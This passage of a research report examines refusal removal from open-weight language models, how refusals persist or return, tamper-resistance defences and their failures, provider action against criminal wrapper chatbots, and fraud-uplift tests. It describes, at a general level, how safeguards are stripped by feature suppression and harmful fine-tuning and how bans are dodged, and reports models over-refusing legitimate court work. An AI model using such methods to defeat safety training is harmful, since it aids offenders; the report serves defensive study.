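| Refusal removal | 32% | 17% | 15% |
| Merging | 34% | 24% | 24% |
| Compression | 32% | 15% | 16% |

For refusal removal, at least 15 of the 32 percentage points must come from something other than outright refusals. Fine-tuning's apparent advantage also nearly disappears. The calculation depends on the judges' scores, and if a judge scored refusals above 1, there could be more refusals than it suggests.

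The difference may arise because refusal removal leaves more disclaimers behind. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested refusal removal for a legitimate purpose. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models to translate and summarise criminal rulings, some of which describe sexual violence in detail, and the models sometimes refuse or add warnings. The researchers removed refusals from one model and tested it on 5,200 requests based on real rulings.

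After the edit, refusals fell from 6.8% to zero, but disclaimers fell only from 7.9% to 5.1%. (The paper's disclaimer figures for the two tasks average about 6.6% before the edit, which would make that fall even smaller.) Fine-tuning on cleaned examples might remove more of the disclaimers.

The real refusals that remain could come from features that the edit missed. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 sets of requests that models decline for different reasons, including danger, missing information and things a model can't do. It found a core of shared features and many others specific to a subject or style of refusal. When the researchers suppressed the feature for safety refusals, models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the sets unrelated to safety. The paper also cites work on backup features that stay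 inactive until the usual ones are suppressed.

The idea that several independent features control refusals is a good explanation for a model that answers questions about malware but still says it can't give financial advice, but it is less convincing for openly criminal requests. In a mixed test by Joad and colleagues, suppressing a single feature unlocked between 0% and 73.5% of the refused requests, depending on the feature and the model. But when Glass and colleagues removed refusals from five models using the method based on one main feature, the average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%. If several independent features normally controlled these refusals, far more of them should have remained.

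Another possibility is that the maker never dealt with certain kinds of harm. Wuhrmann and colleagues adjusted their edit using 50 refused requests of the kind the court needed. The edited model refused nothing in the court test, but 44.5% of the harmful requests in a general safety test still got no harmful answer. The figure was 17.5% for another modified version of the same model, which the researchers found online.

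The contrast fits the idea that refusals survive where the maker didn't look for them. However, the court's version may also have been edited more lightly to preserve its other abilities, and some of the failures could have been poor answers rather than refusals.

In their test, Lin and colleagues found a high share of refusal phrases for adult content, a subject that makers of uncensored models hardly neglect. This counts against neglected categories as the main explanation. Researchers could settle the question by comparing each model's refusals with its training examples, but most makers don't list their data.

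Inheritance from parent models explains other cases. In Lin and colleagues' test, one merged model used refusal phrases in 23 of 55 responses, while its parents used them in 8 and 29. GPT-4o gave the parents harmfulness scores of 4.69 and 3.83, and the merged model 4.65. The merged model seems to have inherited refusal phrases from its more restrained parent and harmful content from the other, so the phrases brought little safety benefit.

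Compressed copies probably account for more inherited refusals in total than merged models do, because there are so many of them. If a popular uncensored model still refuses requests about a certain crime, dozens of compressed copies may do the same. A survey that counts every copy would make one maker's failure to remove a refusal look like a general tendency.

Chance also affects how many refusals a test records. Wuhrmann and colleagues sent each court request to five unmodified models three times. When a model refused or added a disclaimer at least once, it did so all three times in just under a third of cases. If modified models behave similarly, some of their recorded refusals would not recur if the same request were sent again.

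### Refusing and not knowing

A model that doesn't know how to do something may still try to answer, and even a badly wrong answer counts as compliance when graders only count refusals. Lack of knowledge therefore makes answers worse but doesn't explain refusals, unless a grader mistakes "I don't know" for a refusal.

Experiments can distinguish weakened safety behaviour from added dangerous knowledge by measuring knowledge directly. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging chat models, in varying proportions, with the base models they were built from. The merging weakened safety behaviour without adding dangerous knowledge. As the share of the base model increased, the merged models scored as less safe on a test of toxic writing, but their scores on a test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and computer attacks hardly changed, remaining between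 60% and 62% for one model.

The paper also argues that such a merged model is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. This is reasonable if the comparison is only about the knowledge each model contains. But a base model is awkward to use, and a merged model that follows instructions well and refuses less could be more useful to a criminal than either parent model, even if it contains no more knowledge.

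After Wuhrmann and colleagues removed a model's refusals, harmful answers in the general safety test rose from 14.5% to 55.5%, while the score on a broad test of knowledge fell by only 0.7 points. The original model must already have contained much of the information it had been refusing to provide. Removing refusals can't fill gaps in a model's knowledge left by filtering its training text.

### Side effects of refusal removal

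On ordinary tests of ability, removing refusals leaves the rest of the model nearly unchanged, as people often claim. In the Swiss study, scores for common-sense reasoning and following instructions changed by half a point or less, and translations were almost as good as before. The exception was a truthfulness test, where the score fell by 7.1 points.

After the change, the model's summaries seemed to leave out or soften explicit details less often, a side effect that may have been useful to the court. A judge model flagged 12.3% of the original model's summaries for this, compared with 3.7% of the modified model's. The judges disagreed too much about this category for the figures to be reliable, but the researchers' own reading of the summaries also suggested a drop. A member of the court's IT staff also noticed that the modified model was wordier.

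Standard tests mostly measure what a model can do, and could miss a change in its tendencies. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such a change using decisions unrelated to harm. A Google model, an Alibaba model and a modified version of each predicted whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall over the coming week. They did this for 18 weeks and made each prediction five times, giving 21,600 decisions.

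Weekly share prices are nearly impossible to predict, so a consistent difference between two models with the same information reflects their tendencies more than their skill. Because the original models never refused to make a prediction, the edit had no refusals to remove, and any difference was a side effect.

Both modified models were more optimistic than their originals. The Google model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often, and the Alibaba model 7.4 points more often. Fafuła had registered this hypothesis before collecting the data. The market rose during most of the period, but the difference also appeared in weeks when the market fell. Both versions of each model had the same market information.

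After refusals were removed, average stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109 in the Alibaba model and fell by 0.008 in the Google model. The Google model's drop is statistically clear but tiny. However, its share of decisions with confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%, so its confidence shifted more than the average shows. It therefore seems unlikely that removing refusals makes every model bolder.

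Fafuła also asked the models to write a sentence against their own decisions. Words expressing risk or doubt became about a quarter less frequent in the modified Google model's sentences and 63% less frequent in the modified Alibaba model's. Words such as "although" became more common, and the sentences grew longer. Removing refusals might therefore reduce hedging in ordinary answers too. However, Fafuła finalised the list of words only after the experiment, so this result is more tentative than the one about optimism.

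A general loss of ability is an unlikely explanation. The modified models followed the required format every time, and the modified Alibaba model did as well as its original on every instruction-following check. But the modified Google model was slightly less likely than its original to name a specific price that would change its answer. None of the models predicted the market well.

Fafuła's study tested one kind of decision in one language, and its modified models all came from a single maker whose exact procedure isn't public. Some of the changes might therefore come from that maker's methods. The experiment also included no tasks outside finance, so the models could have become more positive about everything. Even so, the results suggest that an uncensored model differs from the original in more than its refusals.

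The study also shows how easily software problems can produce a false result. An earlier trial compared an original and a modified model that had been compressed in different ways, and one of its main findings disappeared when Fafuła used uncompressed versions. Later, an outdated file supplied with the modified Google model garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded those results and reran that part. Researchers who test models from public sites without such checks may attribute to refusal removal changes that have another cause.

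### Whether refusals return under further training

Many people train an uncensored model further after downloading it, perhaps to improve its storytelling or teach it a programming language. Glass and colleagues tested whether this brings refusals back. They removed refusals from five models, then trained each one further in two ordinary ways, neither meant to restore safety.

Refusal removal cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%, and fine-tuning on the general collection of examples then raised it to 61%. By the researchers' measure, the fine-tuning reversed an average of 69% of the effect of refusal removal. Final refusal rates ranged from 45% to 86% across models, and one model refused slightly more often than it had originally.

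The other training used rewards from a model that scored each response, and the average refusal rate reached only 7%. Refusal removal lost about 2% of its effect. The two procedures also used different data and settings, so these results don't show that reward training preserves uncensored behaviour in general. The fine-tuning examples included refusals for the model to copy, while the reward training only gave low scores to harmful answers on a small number of requests.

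The training data probably explains most of the recovery. Glass and colleagues used a similar edit to make the same models give shorter answers, then fine-tuned them on the same data, which contained little that would push them back toward longer answers. The brevity edit kept 73% of its effect on average, compared with 31% for refusal removal. However, one of the five models returned to its original answer length, so the data can't be the whole explanation.

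Surprisingly, even where refusals had largely returned, further training had reversed less than 1% of the edit to the weights, so the models were apparently refusing by some other means. Glass and colleagues did not trace the mechanism, which could involve existing backup features or something new. In Kadadekar's compressed models, many of the refusals were gone even though the refusal feature was almost intact. In both cases, inspecting the main refusal feature would give the wrong idea of how the model behaves.

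Some refusals by models advertised as uncensored may occur because further training accidentally restored the behaviour. A hobbyist could take a model that hardly ever refuses, train it on many ordinary conversations, and publish the result as uncensored. If one in a thousand of those conversations contains a refusal, the new model may refuse quite often. The hobbyist might not notice if they tested only its storytelling.

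An uncensored model can start refusing again after ordinary training, but this isn't a dependable safeguard. Someone who wants the model uncensored can choose training examples without refusals or not train it further. Developers who want a model to keep refusing after someone tries to remove its refusals have to train it specifically for that.

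## Can safety behaviour be made to survive modification?

So far, no published defence reliably stops someone who has a model's weights from removing its refusals. Some defences make removal slower or more expensive, and leaving dangerous material out of the training text can keep a model from learning things it might later reveal. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can also add safeguards that customers can't alter.

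### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Anyone with a copy of a model can change its safety tuning, because the tuning is part of the weights. A hosted model also has filters and account checks that only the provider can switch off, but these don't come with a downloaded model. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to build in whatever protection it wants before release. Testing beforehand how the model behaves with its safeguards removed would help, but *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that developers were doing this thoroughly.

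A claim that a safeguard resists tampering should state its limits. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares such claims to the ratings of household safes. One common rating means that a safe withstands an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover longer attempts or other tools.

### A test of 21 models

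*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Waterloo in Canada and the non-profit research group FAR.AI, is the broadest test of this kind. It covers 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion weights. Sixteen are ordinary base or chat models, and the other five are versions of a single chat model that various researchers had trained to resist tampering.

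The team tested each model against nine kinds of tampering. Some imitated accidental tampering, such as a company fine-tuning a model on its own harmless data. Others were deliberate attempts to remove safeguards, mostly by fine-tuning on harmful examples. For each combination of model and attack, a program tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful.

The chosen version also had to keep at least 90% of the model's original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this rule, the program could have picked a model that agreed to every request but answered badly. When the researchers dropped the rule, one model's score on this test fell from 59% to 18%.

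Harmfulness scores ranged from 0 to 1, depending on whether the answer complied and how specific and convincing it was. A vague, hedged answer therefore scored lower than a full one, so an average of 0.85 doesn't mean that a model complied with 85% of requests.

Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90 under the worst attack and averaged 0.82 to 0.85 across all the deliberate attacks. Most of the attacks worked, so an attacker would not have needed a particular one. Harmless fine-tuning did less damage. One chat model averaged 0.35 after it, compared with 0.85 after the deliberate attacks.

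Differences between undefended models were mostly small and followed no consistent pattern. In one family, chat models usually ended up less harmful than their base models (an average of 0.76 against 0.84 at one size). In another family, the chat models ended up slightly more harmful. After tampering, they refused about as often as the base models but seemed to write better answers. Training a model to be a good assistant can apparently also make it more useful to a criminal once its refusals are gone.

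One chat model scored 0.64 before anyone had tampered with it, so its high final score reflects weak safety tuning as much as weak resistance to tampering.

University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, the announcement of the study, describes the 21 models as among the most popular open-weight models. This is a slight overstatement, since five are research versions and all are much smaller than the leading open-weight models of 2026. But the conclusion probably holds for larger models too, since models with 32 and 70 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.93 in preliminary tests with fewer kinds of attack.

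Newer models are not uniformly harder to strip of their refusals either, as Young found.

### Training meant to resist tampering

Developers can try to make a model resist tampering by simulating it during training. The best-known method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), repeatedly imitates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the model stays safe afterwards. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced it mainly to keep a model from regaining knowledge about biological, chemical and computer attacks.

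TAR was tested against 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks in each of these areas. Most of these attacks defeated older safeguards. TAR withstood a wide range of the attacks, but it was not designed to stop jailbreaks.

Qi and colleagues then tested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. The RepNoise paper had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used the same model, code and data but shuffled the training examples, which the original code had always kept in the same order. This sort of random variation was enough to make both defences fail in some runs.

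Small changes to the fine-tuning program or to the format of the test questions could also greatly change the results. Qi and colleagues don't dismiss such defences, which may still make attacks harder, but a defence that depends on the order of the attacker's examples offers little protection.

The Waterloo and FAR.AI study reached a similar conclusion two years later. Its TAR-protected chat model had a worst-case harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the undefended version. However, few people would want to use the protected model, because it scored only about 18% on the general test before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. Eight points of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers.

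Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, to three models. Four defences barely changed average harmfulness on two of the models. Two others seriously damaged general ability in one family of models, and harmfulness after an attack was still at least 0.70. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Some of these defences were designed for weaker attacks, so the researchers adjusted two of them to resist a much shorter attack that used little harmful data. In the best case, this cut the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every version still scored at least 0.82. Such training might be worth using to protect against accidents or half-hearted attempts, if it doesn't damage the model too much.

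A defence against fine-tuning may also fail against an attack that involves no fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests refusal removal on models protected by TAR and by SEAM. SEAM is meant to make a model lose its general abilities if someone fine-tunes it on harmful material. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer before and after refusal removal, for one model and three public sets of requests.

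| Set of requests | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

The second figure in each pair favours the attacker because it counts a request as a success if any of 96 differently edited versions of the model gave a harmful answer. When the researchers chose one version in advance, the success rate on BeaverTails was 58% against SEAM and 6% against TAR.

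TAR seems to do much better than SEAM, but its results are hard to trust. Before any attack, the model with TAR answered more HarmBench requests than the model without it. For what appears to be the same attack, one table in the paper gives 62% for AdvBench and 33% for HarmBench, while another gives 68% and 77%. Young's literature survey cites success rates of 79% to 98% against such defences, compared with 99% without them. If those figures are right, TAR adds little protection against refusal removal.

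This may be less surprising than it looks because, according to Qi and colleagues, the original TAR paper reported only marginal success when the method was used to protect refusals instead of to suppress knowledge.

Kuo and colleagues also found that the defences generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions. They propose adding simulated refusal removal to the training, which reduced the success of their attacks by 10% to 20%. Young cites a similar method that suppresses the refusal feature during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. This cut the success of one attack from 53% to 10%. The Waterloo and FAR.AI study included a model with this type of defence, and at least one of the study's other attacks still got past the defence.

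Another defence in Young's survey is to train the model to give false answers to most hazardous requests once someone removes its refusals. These answers could waste a criminal's time, but they could also mislead a safety researcher who removes a model's refusals to test its knowledge.

### Hiding the refusal feature

In August 2026 Truong, an independent researcher, proposed protecting a model's refusals from removal by making them harder to find. People who remove refusals usually locate the refusal feature by comparing the model's internal numbers on harmful and harmless requests. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) describes an edit that replaces this feature with random stand-ins, or aliases, and a second edit that adjusts later parts of the model so that the aliases still lead to a refusal. The model should then refuse as before, but the comparison should give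 a less clear result.

Truong tested the method on two models, one with 8 billion weights and one with 9 billion. After adding the aliases, he searched for the refusal feature again and removed what he found. The table shows a refusal score (higher means a stronger tendency to refuse) and the share of school mathematics problems the models solved.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal score before removal, no aliases | 10.0 | 7.1 |
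| Refusal score after removal, no aliases | 5.7 | −16.0 |
| Refusal score after removal, with aliases | 7.8 | −1.3 |
| Mathematics problems solved, no aliases | 70.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics problems solved, with aliases | 68.8% | 33.6% |

The first model kept more of its tendency to refuse, with little loss of performance. The second model's refusal score improved much more but was still negative, and Truong acknowledges that the removal partly succeeded. That model's success rate at mathematics also fell by about two-fifths, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell by nearly five points.

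These scores are difficult to translate into a risk. Truong reports that the models with aliases gave harmful answers to about 1% of test requests, but the unprotected models did so for only 2%. Both figures must describe the models before anyone removed their refusals, since an unprotected model with a score of −16 would be unlikely to refuse so consistently. The paper therefore doesn't show how many harmful requests a protected model would answer after an attack.

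Developers have to apply aliases before a model's first release. Aliases can't protect models already in circulation, because an attacker can work on the original public weights. The method also targets only one way of removing refusals and includes no specific defence against fine-tuning. Young warns that defences like this may lose their value as newer removal methods stop relying on a single feature. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of aliases yet.

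### Leaving dangerous material out of the training text

A model that no longer refuses anything still can't reveal what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some, they first removed training documents about areas of biology that might help someone develop a weapon.

A keyword list flagged documents that contained at least two suspicious terms. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. In a milder version, a small model reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

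The researchers tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless biology. A model could get 46% of the original test right just by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They showed no measurable loss of ability outside biology.

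The filtered models also resisted learning the missing material for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (a step is one small adjustment of the weights) on about 300 million tokens, or pieces of words, of relevant scientific text. The researchers report that attackers could undo earlier defences within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not teach the models this material, though it quickly undid a defence added after training.

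O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not many, because someone who can run a hundred can usually run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to get. Theirs was part of a public collection of biology, chemistry and computer security data that cost over $200,000 to make, including the tests.

Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user puts in the prompt or that a search tool supplies. A second defence, which disrupts the model's processing of such material, helped, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The researchers note that the model may add little help in such cases, since a person with the search tool could look up the same information.

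Filtering training data also doesn't reliably make a model less likely to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text from the training data did not consistently make models harder to turn harmful by fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering keeps a model from learning precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or compliance.

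Filtering training data is of limited use against ordinary crime. Writing a phishing email mostly takes the ability to write a convincing email, and no filter could remove that ability without ruining the model. Much of the work of writing malware is also ordinary programming. Filtering makes more sense for biological weapons, where a model's specialised knowledge matters more.

Outside tests have cast some doubt on how well filtering resists retraining. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, one filtered and one unfiltered, for 293 steps each. They then repeated this after rewriting some of the weights in a way that affects how quickly a model learns but not how it answers.

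| Model | Correct on training questions | Correct on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The rewritten filtered model caught up on the training questions. The slowed unfiltered model did slightly worse than the original filtered one on new questions, even though its training text had included all the biology. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the filtered model had seemed resistant only because of how its weights happened to be arranged. They also prove that a model can contain no information about a subject and still learn it in a single step, so missing knowledge alone doesn't guarantee slow relearning.

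That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. On new questions, which are the better test of whether a model has learned a subject, the rewriting closed only about 60% of the gap. The remaining gap of six points could be chance, as there were only three runs of each kind. The test was also far shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this amount of training. Their result doesn't affect the finding that filtered models lack the knowledge when they are released.

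Other studies also support filtering, but estimates of its advantage vary. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material and compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. For models with 1.8 billion weights, undoing the removal of whole documents took only 1.5 times as much retraining text as undoing unlearning, while undoing the removal of individual tokens took 13 times as much. The figure for whole documents is much smaller than the more than tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, though the two studies used different models, subjects and rival defences.

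Researchers are also trying to improve on filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes training that confines unwanted knowledge to parts of the model that developers can then delete. The resulting model was slow to relearn that knowledge. It was also slightly worse at general knowledge than filtered models, but being a weaker model did not fully explain the slow relearning. *DETER* (2026) reports that actively suppressing a subject during the first stage of training makes it slower to relearn than filtering alone does, with little change in general performance. But its two largest models caught up with an unfiltered model well before the retraining reached 0.08% of the original training.

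### What providers do about wrapper services

A wrapper service has to send its customers' requests to the model's provider, so the provider has a chance to notice the service and stop it. Google lists three measures against misuse of its Gemini models: classifiers (programs that detect suspicious content), protections within the model, and disabling malicious accounts.

Google used these measures against Xanthorox, the criminal chatbot that ran on rented Google models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in February that the company had disabled every account and project it could link to the service. The group also says Google uses what it learns from such cases to improve its classifiers and models. Once a provider makes such an improvement, it applies to every customer.

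Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of them run by financially motivated criminals. After each case, Anthropic used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

Filters on individual requests seem to stop fewer harmful requests than one might expect. In Li and colleagues' test of mainstream models, the models' own refusals stopped far more than the filters did, and jailbreaks target those refusals. For wrapper services, monitoring accounts may therefore matter more than filtering requests, since a seller sends many customers' requests through the same connection. Kriminal.ai, for example, added the same block of hidden instructions to every request, which a provider should be able to recognise easily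 after seeing it once. However, a seller can change the wording, as the seller of the Grok-based WormGPT did within days.

Account bans have limits too. Xanthorox used several companies' products, so a ban by Google alone would not necessarily shut it down. Criminals also steal and resell the digital keys that paying customers use to access a model. A provider that blocks a stolen key cuts off the victim as well, and the thief can switch to another key.

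The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes more organised ways to get around bans. Some groups register accounts automatically and discard them after a free trial. Others pool many accounts from several providers behind a single connection, which makes it harder to see what any one user is doing. The detailed examples involve groups linked to China, not sellers of criminal chatbots, but the same methods could also work for a seller. Google Threat Intelligence Group suggests that providers look for the network addresses and other technical traces of these pooling services, instead of judging each account separately.

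None of this affects a model that someone runs on their own computer. A developer that discovers a new form of misuse can only improve the next release, and people can keep using the old one. Sites that host modified models can take them down, but that doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

A provider can sometimes restrict a criminal's use of an open-weight model, because many people rent such models instead of running them on their own computers. Kriminal.ai apparently got its Meta and Mistral models through an intermediary, which could filter the requests or close the account, as Google can. The seller could then run the models on its own computers, but it would have to pay for and maintain the hardware.

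## How much do these models add to the risk of illegal help?

An uncensored model adds to the risk of crime only when it gives an offender better help than they could have got elsewhere. That depends on how easily people can obtain the model, how often it answers illegal requests, how capable it is, and how much offenders use it. If any of these is low, the added risk is limited. Even a model that answers every request adds little risk if its answers are wrong or if it costs more to run than the crime would bring in.

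### Availability

Uncensored models are easy to find. 10a Labs searched a large public hosting site for uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 originals, meaning models that someone had modified rather than just copied, and 8,164 compressed copies. After a tool automated the removal of refusals in November 2025, monthly production of originals nearly quadrupled, and the number of people and groups making them grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

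Other counts differ because they measure different things. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports more than 29,000 repositories (model download pages) advertising uncensored or unprotected models in late September 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), writing for the AI news site Transformer, reports over 6,500 in July, counting only models with certain tags. When 10a Labs sorted its own search results, about 30% turned out to be something else, so counts based only on descriptions may be too high.

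The total number of uncensored models hardly matters to an offender who needs only one. Ease of use probably matters more. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications that use uncensored models and classed 411 as explicitly malicious. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The growth sped up before the removal tool existed, at about the time models became much easier to install. About 30% of the applications used models from a single family, although their developers had thousands of models to choose from.

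A malicious application may have no users. The 1,643 applications averaged about seven stars each (11,600 in total), which are bookmarks that visitors give to projects they like. Download figures suggest much wider interest in the models themselves. In The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the developer of the removal tool says people have used it to make more than 3,500 models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total. These are the developer's own figures, and one person can download many models or never open them.

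### Takedowns and hosting rules

Taking down one copy of an uncensored model does little, because other copies remain under separate accounts, in different formats and on different sites. One account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared from the hosting site after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs writes that these models persist as copies elsewhere but doesn't say how many it could still find. If the site removed 90% of the 11,635 originals and copies, more than 1,100 would be left.

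Deleting every uncensored model might not keep them out of circulation for long, since people can make new ones from the unmodified models. The tool's developer told the Financial Times (in a report carried by The Irish Times) that he had removed the safeguards from a new Google model within 90 minutes of its release. According to Michigan Public, he is also working to keep the tool available in case hosting sites take down modified models.

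Takedowns would probably achieve more against the accounts that compress and republish models than against the people who modify them. Most makers of uncensored models have published only one, whereas three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. Large models are hard to run on an ordinary computer unless someone compresses them, so removing those accounts could make new models less convenient to use for a while. But much of the accounts' work is automated, and somebody else could take it over.

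Hosting sites' own rules seem to have had limited effect so far. Stokel-Walker reports that a hosting site removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many other stripped models stayed up. The site says it regularly moderates content that breaks its policies, and warns that some proposals for stricter control could undermine open research.

One weakness of a rule against models made for harmful purposes is that a maker can describe the same weights as a research tool. The International AI Safety Report, which Michigan Public quotes, acknowledges that legitimate and malicious uses can be hard to tell apart once weights are public.

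Still, inconvenience may deter more people than expected. 10a Labs' figures suggest that developers build more applications with models that are easier to install. If so, making uncensored models harder to find and install should reduce their use, especially among people who are only mildly interested.

### Refusals when another model is available

In the test by Lin and colleagues, about 30% of uncensored models' responses to harmful requests contained a refusal phrase. Even if all of these had been real refusals, the risk would not fall by 30%, because a user who gets a refusal can try another model.

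Suppose that each model refuses a share $r$ of harmful requests, and that one model's refusal tells us nothing about whether the next will refuse. The chance that $n$ models all refuse the same request is then

$$r^n$$

With $r = 0.3$, the chance that every model refuses is 9% for two models and 2.7% for three. Real models are less independent than this assumes, since many come from the same original model or learned from the same examples. If they all refused the same 30% of requests, changing models would not help at all. The real chance is probably between these two cases and will vary with the subject.

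Some users don't need a second model to get past a refusal. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes an unmodified open-weight model that sometimes refused certain technical tasks in a government test but accepted them when the testers tried again.

The effect of a refusal also depends on how many people give up after one. If 40% of people who are refused give up and the rest eventually get their answer, a 30% refusal rate prevents 12% of the harmful answers. Those who give up are likely to be impulsive or half-hearted, rather than professional fraudsters, who will keep looking.

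Determined offenders also choose which model to use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, argues that advanced AI is "only as safe as its weakest model". The group estimated what it would cost an attacker to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Cost is a more useful measure than an average refusal rate because an attacker can pay for the cheapest option and ignore the others.

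The risk that models add to a given crime depends on the least restricted model that is capable enough to help with it. A tiny model that answers everything has the weakest safeguards, but it adds less danger than a capable model with no safeguards would. Almost any uncensored model can write a phishing email, because that takes very little ability. Fewer are capable enough to help with harder crimes.

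### The gap between open-weight and closed models

Removing the refusals from an open-weight model produces an uncensored model that is usually no more capable than the original. The most capable models are closed, meaning that their developers don't release the weights.

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, gives a looser estimate of less than a year for capabilities in general.

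New abilities may not all spread on the schedule these figures show. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large improvements in hacking ability that the newest closed models showed in spring 2026.

The gap between closed and open-weight models gives people who defend computer networks time to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without comparable safeguards. If a closed model first became able to do something dangerous in January, and the gap AISI measured held, an open-weight model could do it between May and August, and an uncensored version might follow within days.

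Most uncensored models, however, are not versions of the best open-weight models. Of the repositories 10a Labs found, 41% contained models with between 3 and 8 billion weights, which run on an ordinary gaming computer or laptop. One leading open-weight model released in July 2026 has 2.8 trillion weights. Running a model that large takes expensive equipment, so a well-funded criminal group could do it more easily than a teenager could. That difference would disappear if someone offered an uncensored version as an online service.

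### A British government test with fraud

The most useful evidence on fraud comes from AISI. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested two uncensored models and 12 ordinary ones on romance scams, identity theft and impersonation of company executives. Law enforcement and policy experts helped design the tests.

Each test was a conversation of 12 fixed requests that followed a crime from planning to expansion. The user admitted a criminal purpose in half of the conversations and gave an innocent-sounding reason in the other half.

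A judge model graded every answer on two scales from 1 to 6, where 1 meant a refusal or no response. One scale measured how usable the answer was, with 2 for generic information, 3 for a draft that needed more work and 4 for material ready to use. The other measured the information in the answer, with 2 for what a basic web search would return, 3 for information organised more efficiently than a person could manage by hand and 4 for detailed guidance.

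| Share of answers that scored 4 or higher | All 14 models | Two uncensored models |
|---|---|---|
| Usable material | 5.6% | 22.5% |
| Information | 7.5% | 10.7% |

The figures for all 14 models include the two uncensored ones, which supplied about one answer in 15, judging by the number of configurations tested. The rates for ordinary models alone were therefore probably about 4.4% and 7.3%. On these estimates, the uncensored models were about five times as likely as ordinary ones to produce ready-to-use material, but only about one and a half times as likely to give detailed guidance.

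That pattern makes sense, because removing refusals makes a model more likely to write the scam message but adds nothing to its knowledge of how fraud works. The two uncensored models were also fairly small, with 8 and 24 billion weights, and probably had less knowledge than some of the others. A larger uncensored model might do better on both scales.

Mai and colleagues conclude that current models give relatively little extra help with fraud and cybercrime unless the user makes an extensive effort to get round the safeguards. This may understate the problem. A fraudster who writes poor English can gain a lot from a fluent message, even if it contains no new information. The tests also covered only text, while much of the reported fraud involving AI uses fake images and video.

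The study may also have overestimated the models' contribution, because it had no group of people doing the same tasks with a search engine and relied on experts to judge what a search would find. If the experts underestimated what is already online, the models' contribution was even smaller than the scores indicate.

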